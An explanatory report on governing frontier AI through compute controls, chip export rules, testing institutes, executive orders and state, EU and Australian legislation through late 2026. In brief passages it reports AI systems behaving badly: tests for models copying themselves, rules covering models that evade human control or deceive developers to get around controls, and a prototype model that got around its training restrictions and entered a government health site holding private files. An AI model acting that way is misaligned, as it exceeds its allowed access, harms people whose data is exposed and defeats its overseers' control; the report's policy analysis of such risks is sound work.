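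Saif Khan, also at CSET, wrote about the chips themselves. *Transformative AI and Compute [Summary]*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends his *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* as an introduction, so people in the existential-risk community were learning about the industry from security analysts. In 2020 Khan and Carrick Flynn argued that democracies should restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to keep China dependent on them for advanced chips. The Oxford and Georgetown researchers relied on the same facts about the chip industry, but keeping China dependent is a very different aim from making every developer safer.

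### Shavit's scheme for checking training runs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model, proposes a way for governments to enforce rules on training and check one another's compliance. This is difficult because training a useful model and training one meant for crime require the same hardware and look the same from outside. Shavit assumed that a developer would break a rule only if it could still appear to comply, and designed the scheme to make violations hard to hide, even for a state with skilled hackers.

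First, built-in software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights from the chip's memory. Second, the developer would keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would take a random sample of chips and ask for the transcript that matched each snapshot. The two sides would then check whether the training described in the transcript would have produced those weights. Digital fingerprints of the files would let them do much of this without exposing the developer's secrets. Third, chip-producing countries would track sales so that nobody could build up a hidden stock of chips.

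Sampling makes the scheme practical. Suppose a forbidden run used a fraction f of a developer's chips, and each of those chips saved at least one snapshot. The chance that a random sample of n chips contains at least one of them is approximately:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^n

If the run used 5% of the chips, sampling 60 of them would catch it about 95% of the time. That rate is nearly the same whether the developer owns 10,000 chips or 100,000.

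Shavit acknowledges that the scheme has large gaps. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. The scheme could not detect small training runs, and once a forbidden model existed, people could copy it and run it on ordinary hardware. Shavit thought it would be unethical to police personal computers to prevent this. The paper also leaves several technical problems open and describes what researchers would have to build before governments could rely on such a system.

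### Why chips are easier to control than data or code

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest statement of the case. Five of its 19 authors worked at OpenAI and four at GovAI. The others included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the economist Diane Coyle. The authors described many possible policies but disagreed about which, if any, governments should adopt.

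They first argue that compute matters a great deal to the most capable models, because developers have reliably improved performance by using more of it. They then name four properties that make compute practical to govern.

Compute is detectable because large clusters are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon cluster with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each unit of eight chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A government can find such a site through building permits, power contracts or satellite images. However, it cannot tell from outside what the chips are computing, and a determined owner might hide them underground.

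Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm once it is published. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

Officials can quantify computing power by counting chips and measuring their speed, memory and connections. They have no comparable unit for researchers' talent, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state can track people.

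Finally, few companies make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote. This concentration strengthens the other three properties, because governments that want to count or withhold chips need only deal with a few firms.

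A government could instead regulate how people use finished models, as it does with most products. Sastry and colleagues expect such rules too, but consider them insufficient for the worst risks, because one copy of a model runs on few chips, thieves can steal it, and a dangerous system could cause harm inside the company that built it before release.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

The four properties could give governments three abilities. The first is visibility, which means knowing who is developing advanced AI and with what resources. One mechanism is an international registry to which makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an advanced chip. Each chip would carry a hard-to-forge identifier, so auditors could compare the records with the chips in a data centre and hold someone responsible for any that were missing. Cloud companies would also have to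 identify large customers, since most developers rent their chips.

Allocation means influencing who gets compute and when. Governments already do this when they give universities time on public supercomputers. A more drastic version is a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments would buy most of the newest chips at market prices and control their release. Sastry and colleagues imagine a review every six months. If AI seemed to be advancing too fast for society to adapt, the reserve might fill only half of each order and hold back the rest until the next review. Meanwhile, it could rent out the retained chips for low-risk work. But the chips would lose value in storage, prices would rise, and a few officials would gain unusual power over a whole field of technology.

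A regulator could enforce its rules by requiring chips to carry a digital licence that expired unless the regulator renewed it. Once the licence expired, the chip would slow down or stop. This could work against an owner who ignored fines, but an attacker who gained control of the licensing system could shut down computers that people depended on. Sastry and colleagues call such mechanisms highly speculative and suggest them only for cases where the expected harm is extremely high.

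The argument is stronger for visibility than for the other two abilities. A registry mostly needs record-keeping and cooperation from a few firms. A reserve requires officials to judge how fast a technology should advance, and a remote licence needs security hardware that can withstand a hostile owner. Being able to count chips helps officials with all three, but it doesn't make them equally feasible or justified.

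### The comparison with uranium

Supporters of compute governance often compare chips with uranium. Shavit points out that the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, depending on how long they run and how operators arrange them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not turn civilian material into weapons. Shavit credits this system with helping limit nuclear weapons to nine countries while 33 gained access to nuclear power.

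Sastry and colleagues compare AI development to uranium enrichment. Miners and processors turn ore into enriched uranium, while factories turn raw materials into chips, which data centres use to train models. Both processes are expensive and need rare equipment, and inspectors can monitor both. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it processes data as a centrifuge processes uranium. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. The dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

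The nuclear parallel works for counting equipment but not for the finished product. A state that obtains a bomb design must still produce or steal fissile material, whereas a person who obtains a model's weights needs no training compute because someone else has already trained the model. Sastry and colleagues regard this as a significant limit of the analogy. Even a perfect chip registry would lose much of its value once a developer published a dangerous model or hackers stole it.

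Physics largely determines how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, but better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Inspectors can detect uranium by its radiation, while a chip gives off none and can pass through a port unnoticed. Inspectors can also infer a good deal about uranium's likely use from its enrichment level, whereas a capable model has many uses.

The history of nuclear controls is less encouraging than it looks in summary. Sastry and colleagues note that governments built the system over decades, mostly in response to crises, and that North Korea still acquired weapons with help from illegal supply networks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also recognises only five states as nuclear powers and asks the others to give up such weapons. Supporters of a similar arrangement for AI would have to persuade most countries to accept rules from the few that make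 chips and train frontier models.

### Risks and guardrails

Sastry and colleagues discuss at length how compute governance could go wrong. Monitoring could reveal private or commercially valuable information, and a regulator's records of frontier training would attract spies. Central control over chips could help governments suppress dissent or help large companies capture the regulator. Licensing could slow a productive industry. The controls would also weaken as training became cheaper and people found ways around restrictions.

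They answer the last problem by arguing that scaling favours the leaders. The compute needed to match GPT-4 will fall, but the compute needed to build the most capable model of the day will keep rising as long as more compute brings better results. Governments could then use the time before an ability spreads to prepare defences against it. This argument assumes that the gravest dangers appear first in the largest models and that governments use the delay well. It already does not cover some specialised models, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and used less than 10^23 operations.

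Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails. Governments should leave small-scale computing and chips not meant for AI alone, and use technology that reveals as little private information as possible. They should reserve advance controls for harms too large for penalties or compensation to put right, and review those controls at least once a year. They should also include legal safeguards, such as public comment on draft rules, protection for whistleblowers and judicial review.

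The first guardrail is the easiest to satisfy, because data-centre AI chips made up only about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. Sastry and colleagues also argue that 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American executive order of 2023, would cost at least $100 million on rented chips, far more than any consumer could afford. That understates the cost, because their calculation uses 2 × 10^25 operations, their figure for GPT-4. At the same prices, 10^26 operations would cost more than $500 million.

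The legal safeguards matter most for throughput legitimacy, but they are the ones a hurried government is most likely to leave out.

### Denying chips and overseeing training

Governments can use control over chips for denial, which keeps advanced chips from a rival state, or for oversight, which lets developers have chips but checks what they train. People often confuse the two, but oversight applies first to developers in the country that imposes it, while denial places no safety duties on them.

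Export controls and frontier AI regulation can support each other. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", which would reward good regulation by letting only countries with certified rules for frontier AI import advanced chips. The 2023 executive order also combined the two by planning identity checks on foreign customers who rent very large amounts of compute. Sastry and colleagues explain that researchers had first proposed such checks to close a gap in the export controls, which let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not buy.

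But denial can also undermine oversight. A country that loses access to foreign chips has a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, and a registry run by today's chipmakers would not cover the chips it produced. Countries also deny chips to rivals they expect not to cooperate, yet oversight across borders needs those rivals' cooperation. Shavit hoped instead that the United States might be able to lift some restrictions if it and China could agree on permitted uses and verify them.

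### The export controls of October 2022

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department prohibited selling Chinese organisations the chips most useful for AI. It also restricted the equipment and software China would need to make such chips itself. The controls covered data-centre chips and exempted consumer products such as gaming cards. The department updated the controls on October 17, 2023.

Rivalry and military concerns drove this decision. According to Shavit, the official reasons included fears that China would use the chips to develop weapons or violate human rights, and were not specific to machine learning. Three weeks before the controls, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. The controls did not require any developer, American or Chinese, to test a model.

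The 2023 update used language slightly closer to that of AI safety. The department asked the public for technical ways to stop buyers from combining many chips to train large models "with capabilities of concern", as Sastry and colleagues quote it. The department was still worried about who would have those capabilities, since the controls left American companies free to train the same models.

Evidence on the controls' effects was mixed when Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024. Smugglers were moving controlled chips, Chinese companies were renting compute abroad, and Huawei was selling a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip. Some critics concluded that the controls had sped up China's drive for self-sufficiency. Others replied that China had been pursuing it long before 2022. Judging whether the controls kept advanced chips from China requires an estimate of how many it would have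 had without them, and neither argument provides one.

### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The 2022 controls had been aimed at China, but this separate rule would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. It gave 18 close allies largely free access and continued to deny chips to countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia. Most other countries, among them India, Poland and Switzerland, faced import limits, which companies could exceed in some cases by meeting security conditions.

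The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials feared that hostile states would use such models for cyberattacks or weapons development, dangers that frontier safety policies also cover. The rule was the closest the United States had come to Belfield's idea of making chip access depend on conduct. But its conditions mainly concerned physical security, cybersecurity and the diversion of chips, and importers did not have to show that their models were safe. Rivalry determined which countries the models were to be kept from, though safety arguments may have helped officials decide which models to protect.

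The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier partners. The China controls that began in 2022 stayed in place. The rule's critics had a point about legitimacy, since countries in the middle group would have faced import limits they had no part in setting. But the administration's reasons for rescinding the rule were commercial and diplomatic, and concerned American influence more than AI safety.

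### H200 sales and chip-location bills

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20, which Nvidia had designed to sell in China under the earlier controls. In January 2026 the Commerce Department switched from a presumption of refusing applications for such sales to reviewing them case by case. Its conditions included independent testing of the chips in the United States and limits on volume.

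Supporters and opponents of the sales both argued mainly in terms of rivalry with China. Supporters said that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprive Huawei of customers. Khan and Flynn had also argued in 2020 for keeping China dependent. Opponents said that the chips would strengthen China's army and its AI companies. A possible safety objection, that more chips mean more large training runs with no agreed oversight, played little visible part in the decision.

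Smuggling led members of Congress to propose a more technical form of control. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip controlled chips with a way to verify their location. One method uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures the time t until the reply arrives. If signals travel at speed v, the distance d between them cannot exceed:

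d ≤ vt / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request was sent, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. The test can therefore confirm that a chip is near the data centre that registered it. A slow reply is inconclusive, since the chip may have been smuggled or the network may be congested.

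Location verification would also help build the registry that Sastry and colleagues described, and Belfield includes location tracking among the chip features that future inspectors might check. Cotton's bill, however, was meant to deny access to chips. The government would learn where a chip was, but it would still need Shavit's snapshots and transcripts to find out what the chip had trained.

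## How governments adopted testing and compute thresholds

Officials need information from the developer or access to the model to learn what a company has trained and what the finished model can do, because chip controls don't reveal either. Since 2023 governments have sought both information and access through agreements, executive orders and statutes. A company can withdraw from an agreement, and a new president can cancel an executive order on the first day in office. A statute is harder to undo because doing so usually requires a legislature or a court.

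### Company promises and international summits

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. White House officials had negotiated the text with the companies, and Congress played no part. The companies promised that staff and outsiders would red-team new models before release, meaning they would attack the models on purpose to find flaws. Testers would check whether a model could help with biological weapons, hack computer systems or copy itself. Barnes's team had begun testing for self-copying shortly before. The companies also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models, share information about risks, and report publicly on what their models could do.

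The promises about testing applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then on the market. The text set no compute threshold, pass mark or penalty. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), Biden's October 2023 executive order built on the promises of the first 15 companies.

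The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Bletchley Declaration had 28 signatories, including the United States and China, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The signatories agreed that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and that their developers had a particular responsibility to test for it. The declaration created no legal duties.

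At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies made more specific promises. They would define the level of risk they considered intolerable without safeguards and explain how they would keep their models below it. If they couldn't keep a model below that level, they would not develop or deploy it. They agreed to publish their policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. However, each company could choose its own thresholds, and companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty.

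Governments had become less enthusiastic about such promises by the Paris summit, where the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration. MeriTalk reports that the declaration from the 2026 summit in New Delhi stressed industry-led voluntary measures and policies that enable innovation, an emphasis close to the Trump administration's.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the companies as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made promises to Biden, were not among them.

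The one-page Accord has four layers. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and ensure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it too, and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

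The promise of outside audits went further than most frontier safety policies. But The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the auditor's task as assessing whether controls operate "as intended". An auditor could therefore confirm that a company's controls work as the company intended without judging whether they are sufficient. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not establish a common, government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to set standards.

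The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that those meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. The signatories accepted that turning the four layers into law over time might make sense, but they did not ask for immediate legislation. Trump described the approach as self-policing.

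On October 4 he also announced a Super Intelligence Force. Its four leaders are senior officials, including Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due at the start of February 2027.

### The British and American testing institutes

Governments needed their own staff who could test models, and Britain was the first to act. In April 2023 it announced a £100 million taskforce on foundation models, and in June OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. It became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November, at the time of the Bletchley summit. Ministers created the institute within a government department, without an act of Parliament, so it relied on companies' consent to test unreleased models.

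AISI began under a Conservative government and continued after Labour won the July 2024 election. In February 2025 Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus further towards crime and national security, and away from bias and freedom of speech.

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the institute examine major new models before and after release. Later that year, the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

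The American institute had no statute protecting it when Trump took office in January 2025. His administration kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the new name as a break with regulation under the pretext of national security. But *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware) found that the core work had changed little, since CAISI still tested frontier models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Under Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, CAISI was to lead assessments related to national security.

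In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI access to models before release. Google's agreement covers Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them of unreleased models. Tom's Hardware counts these five companies as all the major American frontier developers, which leaves out Meta.

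The agreements gave the government access it could not otherwise demand, but CAISI, the institution behind them, was fragile. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lost his job as its director after four days, reportedly because White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. He had given up his Anthropic equity to take the position. Lawmakers had drafted bills to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, but Congress had not passed any of them.

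### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its reporting requirements relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Congress did not vote on using those powers for AI.

The *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), archived by AGORA, applied to "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, work in many contexts, and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer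 had added safeguards. Shevlane and colleagues had similarly recommended rating capabilities without giving credit for refusals.

Officials could not apply that definition to a model that did not yet exist, so the order included a provisional threshold based on training compute. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The Commerce Department was to replace these numbers with its own technical conditions and update those conditions regularly.

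A company planning to train such a model had to tell the government about the training, who owned the weights, and how it protected the training and the weights from theft. It also had to report the results of red-teaming. Until NIST issued guidance for these tests, companies had to report any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication. Companies did not have to pass any test, and the reporting duty gave officials no power to stop a training run or a release.

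Owners of large computing clusters had to report them too. The provisional threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second for machines in one data centre with fast connections. A cluster of that size would need about 320,000 of the A100 chips that Heim and Koessler use as an example. If it ran at its maximum speed, the time t it took to reach the threshold for a model would be:

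t = 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds

That is about 12 days, or five weeks at the one-third efficiency that OpenAI assumed in its 2018 estimates. With both thresholds in place, the government would therefore know about any site that could train a reportable model within weeks, even if the owner had not yet started.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it did not finish it before Biden left office. Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, ending the only federal duty to report large training runs after less than 15 months. The order was one of several Biden-era directives he cancelled that month, as the law firm Akin mentions in *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025).

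### Executive Order 14409

Less than a year and a half later, on June 2, 2026, Trump signed his own order on frontier models, which made review before release voluntary. By May, his administration had reportedly been considering a mandatory review, after Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about AI-enabled hacking. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days of access to advanced models before release, and that the final version reduced this to 30.

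Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has federal agencies develop a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities and sets no compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks, then decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model" and which models qualify. Developers can ask whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developers and the government choose these partners together.

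A capability test measures danger more directly than training compute does, but the government cannot easily score an unreleased model unless the developer hands it over. Under Biden's Order 14110, a company knew from its training plans that it had to report, whereas under Order 14409 a company that does not submit its model may never learn that the model qualifies. Order 14409 also explicitly rules out using this scheme to require licensing or approval before release. It covers only cyberattacks, leaving out the biological weapons and loss of control that Order 14110 included.

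Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the government completed the framework for the tests by its August deadline. The government kept the framework private, and in September the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asking the president to release it.

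### The EU AI Act

The European Union was the first to put a compute threshold for frontier models into a statute. The AI Act, as the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, mainly covered particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 drew attention to general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the member states added the threshold of 10^25 operations in their final negotiations in the autumn of 2023. The Parliament approved the law in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the member states' governments approved it in May.

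A developer whose model reaches the threshold, or will reach it, must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer can then argue that the model lacks the advanced capabilities the law targets. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its scientific panel, and can change the threshold without a new act of Parliament.

Developers of designated models must test them, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce the risks they pose to society as a whole. They must report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The law leaves the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups and published in final form in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to writing a framework, much like a frontier safety policy, that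 sets levels of risk and the steps they will take as a model approaches each one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that do not sign must show by other means that they comply with the law.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

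### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In early 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which became the most demanding frontier AI bill yet to reach an American governor's desk. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and build in the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

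The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, after heavy lobbying on both sides. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill should have considered whether a model was used in risky settings.

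Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, which followed the advice of the expert group Newsom had convened after the veto. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the ban on risky releases and the duty to build in a way to shut models down. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risk and what they do about it, and report on their assessments when they release a model. All developers covered by the law must notify the state's emergency services office of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

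SB 53 makes a company's frontier safety framework enforceable. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. A company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under this law, Anthropic could therefore have dropped its pledge to pause, as long as it explained why.

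*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the approach California took in SB 53. Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore requires companies to disclose evidence about the risks, which lawmakers can use to write better rules later. Government bodies are supposed to verify what companies claim. That verification needs more work, since the paper also concludes that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

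### New York, Illinois and outside audits

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Like SB 53, the act uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and requires large developers to publish their safety plans, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

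The Illinois legislature passed its own frontier AI law, SB 315, in 2026, only weeks before Trump signed Order 14409, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Singer and colleagues say the New York and Illinois frameworks both followed California's example. Illinois added safety audits, which California had included in SB 1047 and then removed from SB 53.

The value of an audit requirement depends on the auditors, and few organisations had experience of checking frontier developers. In autumn 2026 California enacted laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors. Crowell & Moring compare this to the Accord's call for independent external auditors. The Accord lets companies choose their auditors, but a validation process could give outsiders some reason to trust that choice.

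### Federal bills in late 2026

Congress had passed no frontier safety law by the start of December 2026. The main proposal was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), licensed auditors would have checked the largest developers every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also have established CAISI in law with $300 million over three years. In return, states would have lost the power for three years to regulate how developers build models.

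The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. They introduced the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on July 23 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license the outside verifiers and receive incident reports. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). SB 53 gives developers much more freedom to decide what their frameworks contain.

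The bill lists as a critical safety incident a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a planned test and substantially raises the risk of catastrophe. Companies would therefore have to report on a model's dispositions as well as its capabilities. The commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). No earlier American measure had given a federal official such explicit authority over a frontier model.

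Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November 3, 2026 elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. She also wanted new disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

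Other members wanted to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed pausing advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public, and Representative Ted Lieu planned a bill requiring companies to be able to shut their systems down. Wiener, who wrote California's two bills, won a seat in the House and called for independently verified safety standards with fines for breaking them. Trump remains president until January 2029, so until then any of these bills will need his signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

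### Australia's proposal

In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model got around its restrictions during training and entered a section of an Australian government health website that held private files. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). On November 10 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia would legislate binding rules for frontier AI companies.

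*Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, sets out the proposed duties. Companies would have to secure their models throughout development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks, and keep up with changing standards. A new regulator could impose significant penalties, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. The government had not published a draft law or decided which models it would cover.

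A parliamentary committee filled in some of the details in a final report with 46 recommendations. It wanted evaluators to work inside companies and have access similar to an employee's. Few frontier developers train models in Australia, so the committee suggested that foreign companies could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the plan would bar regulators from using information from certain compulsory incident reports to punish the company that made them, though regulators could still investigate independently. This protection might encourage companies to report sooner than OpenAI did.

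### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who adopted it | What brings a model under it | Binding? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Companies, with the White House | More powerful than any model then released | No | Still only promises |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Governments | No defined trigger | No | Later summits changed emphasis |
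| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies, at a summit | Thresholds chosen by each company | No | 12 of 20 had published policies by December 2025 |
| US testing agreements, 2024–26 | Single companies and the US institute | Companies' agreement to share models | No duty to join | Five companies taking part |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Six companies and the president | Frontier models | No | No common auditor or test |
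| Order 14110, 2023 | President | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological-sequence models | Yes | Revoked January 2025 |
| Order 14409, 2026 | President | Score on a classified cyber test | No, for developers | Framework complete but private |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Parliament and member states | 10^25 operations, or designation | Yes | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Legislature | 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Never took effect | Vetoed |
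| California SB 53, 2025 | Legislature and governor | 10^26 operations; most duties also depend on revenue | Yes | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Legislature and governor | 10^26 operations | Yes | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | State lawmakers | Frontier models | Yes | Adds safety audits |
| California auditor laws, 2026 | Legislature and governor | Concern auditors, not models | Yes | Signed |
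| FRONTIER Act | Members of Congress | Frontier models | Would be | Not passed |
| Australian AI Standards | Government proposal | Undecided | Would be | No draft law |

### Origins and survival

Most of the testing rules began as company commitments. Barnes's team tested for self-replication in early 2023, companies promised that July to look for it, and in October Biden required them to report what they had found. Safety policies similarly began with Anthropic's first version, followed by the Seoul commitments, the European code and the laws of three American states. This was broadly the order Barnes had planned, although lawmakers usually required companies to have a policy without saying how dangerous a model must be before the company must stop.

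Governments introduced fixed compute thresholds. Anthropic's first policy used compute only to schedule repeat tests, which were due after each fourfold increase in a measure that combined compute with improvements in training methods. The White House commitments defined which models they covered by comparison with existing ones. Executive Order 14110 replaced that comparison with a fixed amount of compute because officials needed to tell companies in advance which of them had to report.

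Trump ended the order and its federal reporting duty, but the 10^26 threshold survived in California and New York statutes, which he could not revoke. Federal testing also continued, even though no law protected CAISI. The Trump administration was willing to examine models that companies chose to share, and it expanded this work as fears about hacking grew. Britain's AISI also survived a change of government. Both governments renamed their institutes and made them focus more on security, but neither institute gained the power to require companies to share models.

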